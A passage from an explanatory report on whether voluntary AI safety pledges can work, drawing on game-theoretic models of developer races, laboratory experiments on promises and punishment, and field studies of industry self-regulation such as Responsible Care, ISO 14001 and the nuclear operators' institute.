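- Shared upside: both gain a lot if both are careful (a higher R).
- Low exposure: a company loses little if it is careful alone.
- Low advantage: a company gains little by being careless alone (a lower T).
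- Shared downside: both do badly if both are careless (a lower P).

The list suggests measures besides collecting promises, such as insurance or government contracts for careful developers, which could reduce their exposure. Askell and colleagues also recommend correcting mistaken beliefs. For example, if developers' interests conflict less than people believe, pointing this out helps.

Researchers disagree about whether the race between states is a prisoner's dilemma or a problem of trust. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that it is a problem of trust. They assume, as advocates of racing do, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. If so, a race also threatens each state with war and loss of control.

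*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models this choice for two states. A state can race, accepting a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins, or pause, which removes that chance but makes it more likely to lose. The choice depends mainly on how bad each state thinks losing control would be, compared with the benefit of winning safely. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, the paper's formulas imply that both race if they think losing control is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Above about 8.9 times, each pauses whatever the other does. Between those thresholds, a joint pause and a joint race are both stable, and which one happens depends on trust. If the loser keeps 30 per cent of the value of a safe win, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

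When one state is well ahead, it may prefer to pause, because it fears a catastrophe and will probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. A pledge from the leader to pause would then be believable, but it would not be enough to stop the laggard from racing.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, were more cautious. In their model, two countries each choose once, and exactly one is certain to succeed. The countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived downside of hurrying. When the downside is greater, they may still accelerate, though cooperation becomes more stable. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that adding risks that accumulate over time could create conditions for cooperation.

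### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge is a promise to act only if named others, or enough others, do the same. It is particularly useful when the obstacle is a lack of trust, because no one has to fear being careful alone. Alder and Birch could each sign a document that takes effect only when both have signed. Neither loses anything by signing first, and once it takes effect, each prefers to test. Without such a document, they could wait for each other indefinitely.

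In a prisoner's dilemma, both companies would sign a conditional pledge, but once it took effect each would gain by secretly skipping the tests. To prevent this, they would still need either repeated dealings and quick detection, or a penalty.

Treaties often contain a conditional pledge in the form of a minimum participation clause, which delays the treaty until enough states have ratified it. In the example with ten parties, a clause that requires all ten is not credible. If it were, each party would have a reason to sign, because refusing would destroy the agreement and its own gain of 6.5. But if nine had signed and the tenth refused, the nine would gain 5.5 each by dropping the clause and going ahead, so the tenth can expect a free ride. A clause that requires four parties is credible, because three would not go ahead alone. Barrett observed that most treaties attract more members than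 their clauses require. He took this as a sign that the clauses usually help states to coordinate and do not deter free riders.

### Pledges with a penalty for cheating

The most direct model of voluntary safety commitments combines a conditional pledge with a penalty. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models pairs of developers racing for a large prize over about 100 rounds. Safe development costs money and is slower. A developer that wins by unsafe methods risks a disaster in which it loses everything it gained. In a population of 100 developers, those that do badly tend to copy those that do well.

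In their main example, unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast, which creates three zones:

- If the risk of disaster is below about 33 per cent, the developers do better, individually and together, by gambling.
- Between 33 and about 78 per cent, they would do better together if all were safe, but unsafe development spreads.
- Above 78 per cent, caution pays by itself.

A rule that punishes all unsafe development can help in the middle zone, but in the low-risk zone it suppresses risk-taking that benefits the developers. Regulators may not know which zone they are in, especially when a technology is new. Han and colleagues therefore model developers who can choose whether to make a safety commitment with their rival. The commitment takes effect only if both agree, and only a developer that commits and then cheats is punished.

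With this option, unsafe developers who refuse to commit dominate the low-risk zone. In much of the middle zone, the most successful strategy is to commit, act safely with partners that also commit, act unsafely with those that refuse, and punish those that cheat. Refusing to commit therefore has a drawback even without a penalty, because it leads to an unsafe race.

This result depends on the penalty. Either a developer that kept its word or an outside institution must be able to slow the cheater down. The system works well when punishing slows the honest developer much less than it slows the cheater. When it slows both equally, some developers that commit and then cheat survive. Han and colleagues suggest damaging the cheater's reputation, and note that legal contracts could secure compliance. Joining is voluntary in their model, but a commitment backed by an enforceable contract is a binding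 rule. Their result supports letting developers choose whether to accept such a rule much more than it supports promises with no penalty.

The model also leaves out harm to the public, since its disasters destroy only the gains of the developer that took the risk. A 30 per cent risk of a catastrophe that killed bystanders would not be worth taking. The fear of over-regulation in the low-risk zone therefore applies better to commercial failures than to the worst dangers of AI.

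### Slowing down without a referee

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two firms that care only about profit would slow AI development without government intervention. In their model, each firm can change its speed at any time, from 0 (a full stop) to a maximum of 1. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, g, which is less than 1. If the more capable firm advances beyond what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. Until then, neither is in danger.

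A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a smaller rate β. The outcome depends on the hazard, a measure of how quickly disaster becomes likely once the firms race past the safe level:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace, because either would gain by racing whatever the other did.
- If it lies between that figure and (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both stable.
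- If it is above (1 − g)α, pacing is stable and a permanent race is not.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up and g rises to 0.9, the boundaries fall to 0.1 and 0.2. Faster safety research thus makes restraint easier to sustain, even though it also makes racing somewhat less dangerous.

Promises matter most in the middle range, where both firms would be better off pacing but neither can bring this about by slowing down alone. In one example, a firm with a small lead would get a payoff of 0.3396 if it paced until its rival caught up and the rival never slowed. It would get 0.3448 by racing from the start, so it races. An agreement could move both firms to the better outcome, and each would then keep it because a breach would restart the race.

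Fudenberg and Koh also studied the case where each firm's progress stays hidden until it deploys a model. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, pacing in the middle range survives only if the lag before cheating is discovered is short enough, because a cheater can build a lead that its rival never closes. The longest tolerable lag increases with the danger. With the values above, a discount rate of 3 and a constant hazard, their formula gives a limit of about 0.09 units of time when the hazard is 0.6 and about 0.35, roughly four times as long, when it is 0.8. The units don't correspond to a fixed number of months. Firms can shorten the lag by admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing access to a developer.

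These firms can resume development after a pause. In the earlier *Racing to Ruin* (2026), also by Fudenberg and Koh, a firm that stops cannot start again. A firm that has stopped loses for as long as its rival continues, so much depends on how quickly each can see whether the other has stopped. Firms take a smaller risk on each other when they can reverse a pause.

Negotiating an agreement also takes considerable effort. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) considers laboratories that must find a partner, settle how to share their intellectual property, draw up terms without revealing secrets and arrange to check each other. Violations are easier to notice when there are few laboratories, but the laboratories must still take all these steps. Cooperation can increase the expected damage if sharing work speeds up development and the partners pay no fee for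 the added risk.

### Promising in order to prevent a law

Companies may also restrain themselves because they fear the government more than they fear each other. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled this for pollution. In their model, companies first choose how much to clean up voluntarily. Consumers then decide whether to organise and lobby for a law, which is costly. If they do, the companies lobby against them.

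Suppose consumers could win a law worth 10 to them through a campaign that would cost them 4. Companies can prevent the law by offering precautions worth 6, because consumers then gain nothing more by campaigning. If the campaign would cost 9, an offer worth 1 is enough, and if it would cost more than 10, companies don't need to offer anything. If it would cost almost nothing, companies would have to offer nearly everything the law would require, and may prefer to risk the law instead. Companies therefore act voluntarily when the threat of a law is believable but campaigning for it is expensive.

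Under certain conditions, both sides do better this way than by fighting over a law. Maxwell and colleagues also had some evidence that the threat of regulation influences companies. American releases of 17 toxic chemicals, then unregulated, fell by 40 per cent between 1987 and 1992. Releases were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, after adjustment for other differences. The researchers suggested that a federal requirement to disclose releases, in force from 1987, had strengthened the threat of regulation in most states where consumers found it hard to organise. A modest disclosure law may therefore lead companies to make larger voluntary changes.

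The theory supports Marchant's view that soft law works partly because companies want to avoid regulation, but it depends on an assumption that fits AI poorly. Maxwell and colleagues assume that companies cannot take back their voluntary measures, for instance because they have built cleaner equipment. An AI company can publish a safety policy while a bill is before the legislature and weaken it after the bill fails. Consumers who foresaw this would accept the policy in place of a law only if something made the policy hard to reverse, such as a contract or an independent body with lasting powers.

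### What the models leave out

Most of these calculations keep the payoffs fixed, but the temptation to cheat may grow with each generation of AI models. With a d of 0.8 and the other payoffs unchanged, the agreement between Alder and Birch breaks down once T exceeds 11. If both companies could foresee exactly which round this would happen in, they would have no future cooperation to lose by cheating in the round before, or in the one before that, and the agreement would fail from the start. Uncertainty about the timing makes this less likely. The perceived danger may also grow, and in the models of Roussel and colleagues and of Fudenberg and Koh, greater danger favours restraint.

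In these models, the parties also agree about the danger. Abraham and colleagues give both countries the same perceptions, and Roussel and colleagues list differing beliefs as a subject for further work. Disagreement could easily prevent cooperation. With boundaries of 0.5 and 1, a firm that puts the hazard at 0.8 would willingly pace alongside a rival that shared its estimate. But a rival that puts the hazard at 0.4 expects to do better by racing, whatever the first firm does. In that case, evidence that both firms accept would help more than another promise.

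Finally, the race may end. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, nobody ever wins outright, so a firm that falls behind can always respond. In a real race, one company might gain a lead so large that its rivals could no longer punish it. If a company expects its next model to give it such a lead, the threat of punishment won't deter it. Even a small chance that the race will end matters when the temptation is great. Suppose that a company would give the next round a weight of 0.95 if that round were certain to happen, but sees a 10 per cent chance that the race will end first. Its d is then 0.855, which is high enough when T is 5 but too low when T is 20.

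## What laboratory experiments show about promises, talk and punishment

Simple game theory predicts that talking beforehand will change nothing if players gain by cheating whatever the others do and nobody can enforce an agreement. It also predicts that nobody will pay to punish a cheat unless doing so benefits them later. Researchers have tested both predictions by paying people to play such games. Most players who make promises keep them, and many spend their own money to punish those who don't.

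### Talk, fines, and the two together

Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, compared agreements alone, punishment alone and the two together. The game resembles a shared fishing ground. In each round, eight players each divide 10 or 25 tokens between an investment with a fixed return and a shared resource, which pays well until the group puts too much into it. Players took home 15 to 25 dollars. The group earns most if it puts a total of 36 tokens into the resource (Ostrom, 2002, *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions*). If all the players look after only themselves, the prediction is that they will put in 64 and earn 39 per cent of the maximum.

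Some groups could meet and talk, then returned to their terminals to decide in private. Nobody enforced what they agreed. Other groups could pay a fee to fine a player. With 25 tokens each, the groups achieved these shares of the best possible return:

| What the players could do | Before the cost of fines | After the cost of fines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither talk nor fine | 21% | 21% |
| Talk once | 55% | 55% |
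| Talk before every round | 73% | 73% |
| Fine each other without talking | 37% | 9% |
| Talk once, then fine each other | 85% | 67% |
| Talk, then vote to adopt fines | 93% | 90% |

A single conversation more than doubled the return, although it created no penalty for cheating. Ostrom's earlier *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons* (1998) gives a lower figure of 62 per cent for groups that talked before every round, still a large improvement. Fines without talk did more harm than good. Players used them so often that the cost wiped out the gains, and some who had been fined took revenge on people they only suspected of fining them.

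The result for groups that voted for fines calls for some caution. Only four of six groups did so, and they broke their agreements 4 per cent of the time. The two that declined broke theirs 42 per cent of the time and achieved 56 per cent of the best return. Trustworthy groups may have been more willing to adopt fines. The groups that talked once and then had fines imposed are better evidence of the effect of fines, because they did not choose their own rules.

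Players broke their promises more often when cheating was more tempting. Among those who talked before every round, players with 10 tokens, who could do only limited damage, broke their agreements 5 per cent of the time and achieved 99 per cent of the best return. Players with 25 tokens broke theirs 13 per cent of the time. Ostrom compares the two versions to farmers cutting down a forest with handsaws and with chain saws. More capable AI models may likewise make the same promise harder to keep.

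### Why talking helps

Talking seems to do more than help players work out the best plan. Ostrom describes a 1995 experiment in which Moir told players the best plan, and this affected their choices only in the next round. Players who talk also agree on what each will do, learn whether others keep their word, and scold those who don't. In the groups Ostrom studied, players could see that someone had cheated but not who. One complained that "some scumbucket is investing more than we agreed upon", and such remarks often got the cheat to return to the agreement.

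Daniel Balliet combined 45 comparisons from such experiments in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (2010). Communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation on average, a large effect for psychology. Face-to-face discussion had more than twice the effect of written messages. AI companies make most of their promises in published documents, so the results for written messages are probably the better guide to the effect of those documents, though private meetings between company heads may do more.

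### Reading a code of ethics

Professional codes assume instead that people will act well if reminded of their profession's values. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested this by giving 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work. They told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, when deciding what to do. The instruction had no observable effect on their answers.

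The decisions were hypothetical, the participants made no promises to anyone, and some may already have shared the code's values. The result is therefore a reason not to expect much from a published list of principles, but it provides little evidence about an agreement between rivals who know what each has promised to do. Together with Moir's result, it suggests that telling people what they ought to do is a poor substitute for having them agree to do it.

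### Goodwill without a penalty

Fehr and Gächter (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, studied how willing people are to cooperate when they cannot talk. In Zurich, 112 students played in groups of four. In each round, each player received 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a group project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the giver lost 0.6 and the other three gained a total of 1.2. Players earned 20 tokens each if they all kept everything and 32 each if they all gave everything.

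Without punishment, contributions shrank over ten rounds. In groups whose members stayed together, the average contribution in the last round was 3.2 tokens, and 53 per cent of players gave nothing. In groups that the experimenters reshuffled every round, the average was 1.9 and 75 per cent gave nothing.

The same students also played ten rounds in which they could see each member's contribution and pay to reduce that member's earnings. The average contribution in the last round was 12.3 tokens in the reshuffled groups and 18.2 in the stable ones, where 82.5 per cent of players contributed all their tokens. In the stable groups, 89 per cent of the players who were punished for holding back gave more in the next round. Punishment was expensive at first, and for the first three rounds these groups earned less with it than without it. By the last round they earned about 20 per cent more with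 it.

The decline shows how quickly goodwill can fade without support. It doesn't show how quickly people abandon a pledge, because these players had made no promises. It is still a reason not to judge voluntary restraint by its first year. Many players were willing to cooperate at first but gave less when others held back, because they did not want to be exploited.

Punishment doesn't always work. Cason and Gangadharan (2016), in *Swords without covenants do not lead to self-governance*, noted that earlier successes came from games like the one in Zurich, where each token a player gives has the same cost and the same return as the last. In a game with more realistic costs and benefits, non-binding agreements increased cooperation, but letting players punish each other did not. This is closer to Ostrom's result, in which fines helped only after players had agreed on what to fine.

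In *The Competitive Advantage of Sanctioning Institutions* (2006), Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested whether 84 students would choose to live under penalties. Before each of 30 rounds, every student chose between a community whose members could punish or reward each other and one whose members could not. Only about a third chose the community with penalties at first. Free riders in the other community did well until contributions there collapsed. By the end, almost everyone had moved to the community with penalties, where members gave nearly all they had.

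This result is encouraging for pledges that companies can join freely but that punish members who break them. However, each community's project paid only its own members, so anyone who wanted a share had to join. Much of the benefit of safer AI goes to everyone, including developers that don't sign a pledge. The experiment is therefore a better guide to arrangements that reserve some benefits for members, such as shared security information or access to customers.

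### A catastrophe that everyone wants to avoid

In some situations, restraint achieves nothing unless enough people exercise it. Milinski and colleagues created such a situation in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change* (2008). *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the experiment and partly repeats it. Six players started with €40 each and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund in each of ten rounds. If the fund reached €120, they kept whatever they had left. Otherwise, they had a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance of losing it, depending on the version.

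A group could reach the target if each member gave €20 and kept €20. If nobody gave anything, each member would keep an average of €36 at the lowest risk, €20 at the middle one and €4 at the highest. Even at the highest risk, where cooperation was clearly worthwhile, only about half of the groups reached the target. Most of the groups that failed came close, according to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma*, so their members gave most of the money needed and still risked losing what they had kept.

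*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* found that groups did better when players could tell each other how they felt about their prospects, even when the players came from different cultures. Messages encouraged cooperative players to keep giving when the group was falling behind, but had no effect on determined free riders.

Milinski's players knew the target. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested players who knew that a dangerous threshold existed but not exactly where it was. Players proposed a target for the group, pledged an amount and then decided what to give. When they knew the threshold, their proposals, pledges and contributions matched closely. Without that knowledge, they pledged less than they had proposed and gave less than they had pledged. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early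 warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, experiments of this kind have found that groups usually avoid catastrophe when they know the threshold, but that catastrophe is almost certain when they do not.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose ten players must give €100 between them, or each will lose €15. Each has promised €10. If the others keep their promises, a player who gives €1 less saves €1 but loses €15, so nobody has a reason to cheat. In *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes*, Barrett wrote of such cases that "nature herself enforces an agreement to avoid catastrophe". The players still need to coordinate, because nobody would want to give anything if the others gave nothing.

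If the threshold could instead be anywhere between €50 and €150, with equal probability, giving €1 less raises the risk of disaster by only one percentage point. This costs the player 15 cents on average, less than the €1 saved, but it costs the group €1.50. The players are back in a prisoner's dilemma, and self-interest no longer gives them a reason to keep their promises.

A little uncertainty does not do this harm. If the threshold lies between €95 and €105, a player who gives €1 less, leaving the group €1 short of the safe total, raises the risk by ten percentage points. That costs the player €1.50 on average, so cheating again does not pay. In this example, cooperation breaks down once the range is wider than €15. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted a dividing line of this sort in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and found that players'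 behaviour changed sharply around it.

### The unknown danger line in AI

AI developers are in a worse position than the players who faced an uncertain threshold. Nobody knows how capable a model must be before people lose control of it, or can reliably give a range of possible thresholds and the odds of each. Groups did particularly badly when experimenters withheld the odds as well as the threshold, but they did better if members showed early that they would contribute and share the burden fairly.

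A developer deciding whether to train a slightly more capable model therefore resembles the player deciding whether to hold back €1. The developer receives most of the profit from the added capability, while everyone shares the small and uncertain increase in risk. Every developer could agree that a catastrophe would be terrible and still train the more capable model.

Developers can set their own limits in their safety frameworks, and an agreed limit makes a breach easier to recognise. But it does not enforce itself as a known natural threshold would, because a company that slightly exceeds it will usually see no disaster, so someone must still check for breaches and respond to them.

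Better science could help by narrowing the range of possible thresholds, but the experiments suggest that modest progress may change little until the uncertainty is small enough for each developer to see its own restraint as decisive. Even a vague warning has some value, because players cooperate more with an uncertain threshold than with no threshold.

These games differ from AI development because the players' contributions are added together, so a generous player can make up for a mean one. A single AI developer could cross the line alone. If everyone knew where the line was, this would make restraint easier, because each developer would know that crossing it meant disaster. While nobody knows, the outcome depends especially on the most optimistic or reckless developer.

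### Reviewing pledges in public

Under the Paris Agreement, countries choose their own pledges and others review them. AI safety frameworks work similarly when each company writes its own and outsiders compare them. In *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2016) used a laboratory game to test whether such reviews change behaviour. A review was more likely to change the group's target and the players' pledges than their actual contributions. Even when it increased contributions, the effect was fairly small.

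Public scoring could therefore improve AI companies' promises much more than their conduct. Scoring companies on their conduct might work better than scoring them on how ambitious their written policies are, but it requires evidence from inside the company.

Negotiating one commitment for everybody can also lead parties to promise more. The economist Martin Weitzman argued that a party choosing its own pledge has a reason to keep it low, whereas a party negotiating a common standard knows that a higher standard will also make the others do more. Hofmann, Kyriacou and Schmidt (2022), in *A Model United Nations Experiment on Climate Negotiations*, found support for this idea in simulated talks organised with Model United Nations associations. For AI, this idea favours a common minimum for testing over policies that each company writes for itself, though companies would still have to keep to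 that minimum.

### Can students tell us anything about AI companies?

*The Drama of the Commons* (2002) recalls the criticism that early prisoner's dilemma experiments revealed little about life outside the laboratory. This is a serious objection to applying such games to AI. Fehr and Gächter's students earned about 32 dollars each for two hours, while a frontier developer might have to give up billions. The students did not answer to investors, and no player in these games could gain a permanent lead over the others. The experimenters also provided fines that worked and accurate reports of what the group or each player had done, and AI companies have neither for most of their promises.

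Laboratory experiments are useful because they can separate the effect of a rule from the character of the people who accept it. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, students played both with and without punishment, some in one order and some in the other, and gave more with punishment whichever version came first. In a field study, careful people choosing the stricter version might explain such a difference, but they can't explain it here because every student played both.

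Some differences between the experiments and the AI industry make cooperation look harder than it is. Fehr and Gächter prevented players from building reputations, whereas AI companies have reputations to protect and expect to deal with each other again. But the larger stakes in AI probably matter more than reputation, since Ostrom's players broke more promises when they had more to gain. The experiments are therefore better evidence that talk and penalties can change behaviour than of how much they would change it in a race worth billions.

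Researchers have also run these games with people who face such problems at work. In *Cooperativeness and Impatience in the Tragedy of the Commons* (2008), Ernst Fehr and Andreas Leibbrandt had fishers on a lake in north-eastern Brazil play a contribution game for small sums. Those who gave more in the game also showed more restraint at work, fishing with wider-meshed nets that let young fish escape.

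Cárdenas, Stranlund and Willis compared talk with a weakly enforced rule in *Local Environmental Control and Institutional Crowding-Out* (2000). In five Colombian villages, people who used local forests could talk to each other during a game about harvesting. In five others, a regulation set the best level of harvesting and a penalty for exceeding it, but the chance of inspection was only one in sixteen each round. The villagers under the regulation harvested more than those who could only talk, so a binding rule with little enforcement did worse than an agreement with no formal penalty, at least among neighbours who would keep seeing each other after the game.

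## What field studies of other industries found

Many industries have promised to regulate themselves, and researchers have checked some of these promises against years of records. The best records are on pollution, because larger American factories have had to report their toxic chemical releases to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) since 1987. The companies in these studies had far more at stake than the players in laboratory games, but they chose whether to join the voluntary programs, so the studies must correct for the selection effect.

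### Comparing members with non-members

Comparing members of a voluntary programme with non-members can mislead, because companies that choose to join may differ from those that don't. Suppose that factories in a programme cut their pollution by 10 per cent in a year, while those outside it cut theirs by 6 per cent. If the members were already improving four percentage points faster before they joined, the programme had no effect. Selection can also hide a programme's benefits. If the companies that find it hardest to clean up are the ones that join, they may lag behind non-members even though the programme is helping them.

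The EPA's 33/50 programme gave public recognition to companies that promised to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals, the same ones whose decline Maxwell and colleagues linked to the threat of regulation. In *Motivating Without Mandates*, a review of research on voluntary environmental programmes, Coglianese and Nash (2016) report that an early study credited 33/50 with cutting releases by about 28 per cent in three years. Later research found that companies had made most of these cuts before the programme began, and had perhaps joined to take credit for them. In the chemical industry, the benefit disappeared when a researcher left out two chemicals that companies had to phase out anyway under the Montreal Protocol.

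One remedy is to compare the same factory before and after its owner joins, so that lasting differences between factories don't distort the result. Researchers learn little this way if few owners join or leave during the study. Another remedy is to find something that makes a company more likely to join but has no other effect on the factory. Economists call this an instrument, and good ones are hard to find.

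### The chemical industry's Responsible Care

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, so a careful company could do little to save its own reputation. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association, then called the Chemical Manufacturers Association, responded with a programme called Responsible Care and required all of its roughly 180 member companies to take part. By 2000, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop, chemical industries in 45 countries had adopted versions of it.

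Members accepted ten principles and six codes that covered more than 100 management practices. The codes prescribed activities but set no limits on pollution. One required "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much, and a company could satisfy it by using less office paper. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress in an annual report signed by its chief executive. In the programme's first decade, the association expelled nobody for falling short. A board member described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". AI companies' safety frameworks have much the same design, since each developer chooses its own thresholds and largely judges its own compliance.

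The business scholars Andrew King and Michael Lenox published the first large test of the programme, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, in 2000. They used the EPA's data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Large and well-known companies were more likely to be members of the programme, as were companies that polluted more than others in the same business.

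Members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox looked only at changes within the same company or facility, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but this test was weak because few companies joined or left in those years. They concluded that the programme had probably not sped up its members' progress, but were more cautious about saying it had slowed them down.

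The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After Responsible Care began, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at about the same pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped by drawing public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members would understate its benefit.

A later study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, dealt with selection more thoroughly. In an early draft, they explain their method with the example of Dow Chemical. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining Responsible Care costs it less, because it must do some of the work anyway. All its plants are then more likely to be in the programme. But pressure in New Jersey does not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana.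 The researchers could therefore use the circumstances of a company's other plants to predict whether a plant was a member, and see whether the predicted members polluted less. The method would fail if Dow applied in Louisiana what it had learned in New Jersey, but that error would make the programme look better than it was.

*Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) followed 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001 and estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase was equal to roughly four years of that decline. The size of the effect is uncertain. An early draft of the paper, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no effect on average and increases of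 7 to 9 per cent in only a few versions of the analysis.

King and Lenox had anticipated that a promise to pollute less could lead to more pollution. If outsiders cannot tell a careful member from a careless one, membership works like insurance, because a company can point to it after an accident or in a lawsuit. Members may then make less effort because they are under less pressure. An AI pledge could have the same effect if politicians and journalists treat a company's signature as evidence that its models are safe.

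Responsible Care seems to have done better on accidents. Between 1988 and 2001, its members' plants had fewer accidents than comparable plants, by an estimated 0.66 to 2.99 a year per 100 plants, depending on how researchers correct for selection. One plausible reason is that an explosion damages the company's own plant and attracts publicity, while routine pollution mostly harms the neighbours. By the same reasoning, AI companies may be more careful about failures that embarrass them than about risks that fall mainly on others.

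The programme also seems to have protected the industry's reputation, which was part of what the companies wanted. In *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, Barnett and King found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to other companies after a major industry crisis, and less once the industry had a self-regulatory body. King and Lenox point out that overfishing reduces fishermen's own catch, whereas pollution hurt chemical companies mainly through public opinion, which a trade association can influence without reducing the pollution.

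### Whether outside auditors make the difference

The obvious remedy was outside verification. In 2002 a defender of Responsible Care told a student newspaper that the programme had replaced its old codes with a modern management system and added security measures with third-party verification (Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*). From 2005, every member had to obtain certification from an independent auditor.

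Certification made no clear difference. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) compared members with non-members at 821 plants between 1996 and 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) examined 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on the frequency or severity of accidents. These results do not rule out a small benefit, but they are disappointing because many critics had blamed the programme's failure on the lack of outside checks.

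The auditors may have been checking the wrong thing. An auditor who certifies a management system confirms that a company has procedures, staff and records, but a company can have all of these and still pollute. An AI auditor who confirms only that a developer followed its own safety framework would have the same limitation if the framework were weak.

In other industries, audits have been associated with better results. The International Organization for Standardization launched ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, in 1996. To be certified, a facility must review its environmental practices, make a plan to correct problems and assign responsibility for them, and outside auditors usually check the result. In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (2005), Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 American facilities subject to air pollution law, of which 151 were certified by the end of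 2001. After accounting for each facility's earlier violations and the factors that led it to seek certification, they found that certified facilities spent less time violating the law than they would have without certification.

Potoski and Prakash think the standard works because certification is expensive and worth having. Setting up the system and having it audited cost from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per facility. In return, the facility could use a name that regulators and business customers respected, which a company could not get by making the same improvements on its own. In AI, similar benefits might include access to government contracts or cheaper insurance.

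Potoski and Prakash's result is encouraging but modest. Coglianese and Nash report that in later work by the same researchers, certified facilities were out of compliance for only about one week less than others. *Resolving Information Asymmetries in Markets* found that ISO 14001 attracted companies that were already cleaner than average, which then improved further. Because Potoski and Prakash measured compliance with existing law, their study is good evidence that a voluntary standard can help companies meet legal duties, as the EU's code of practice for AI is supposed to do, but weaker evidence that such a standard can replace those duties.

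### The nuclear operators' institute

The most admired case of self-regulation is American nuclear power. In 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, the companies that ran nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). INPO inspects each plant with teams that include experienced staff from other plants. It then rates the plant and shows the ratings to the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the others. The ratings also affect what a company pays for insurance. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book on the institute *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant could ruin all the companies.

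The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, backs up INPO. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice shown the commission its assessment of a plant, and the commission then inspected the plant itself and in one case ordered it to shut down. A company that ignored its peers therefore risked losing its income from the plant.

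Rees judged that INPO had greatly reduced the risk of accidents, and King and Lenox treat it as a success in contrast to Responsible Care. The evidence is weaker than these assessments suggest. All the operators belonged to INPO, so there were no similar American plants outside it for comparison. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger mention that this difficulty is general in concentrated industries, where nearly every company joins a programme at the same time. Federal regulators also tightened their requirements after Three Mile Island, and serious reactor accidents are too rare for a count of them to be strong evidence either way. Rees's detailed account makes it believable that peer pressure changed how companies ran their plants, but it cannot show how much of the improvement came from INPO and how much from the regulator.

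Nuclear companies also had less reason than AI developers to cut corners. Government regulation limited competition among them, so an operator that shut a reactor for repairs did not lose its customers to a rival. The companies could also share safety lessons without revealing much commercially valuable information, whereas AI developers who did so would often be giving useful information to their competitors.

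### How voluntary programmes do on average

Famous cases may be unusual, so surveys of many programmes are useful. *Using regulation as a last resort?* (2015) is the broadest, published by the Royal Society for the Protection of Birds (RSPB), a British conservation charity that campaigns for stronger environmental law. It covered 161 voluntary schemes, just over half in the European Union, and scored them on measures close to three of the tests for AI pledges. Among the schemes with enough information to judge each measure, 57 per cent scored low on participation, 78 per cent on the ambition of their targets and 64 per cent on meeting them. In all, 82 per cent scored low on at least one measure.

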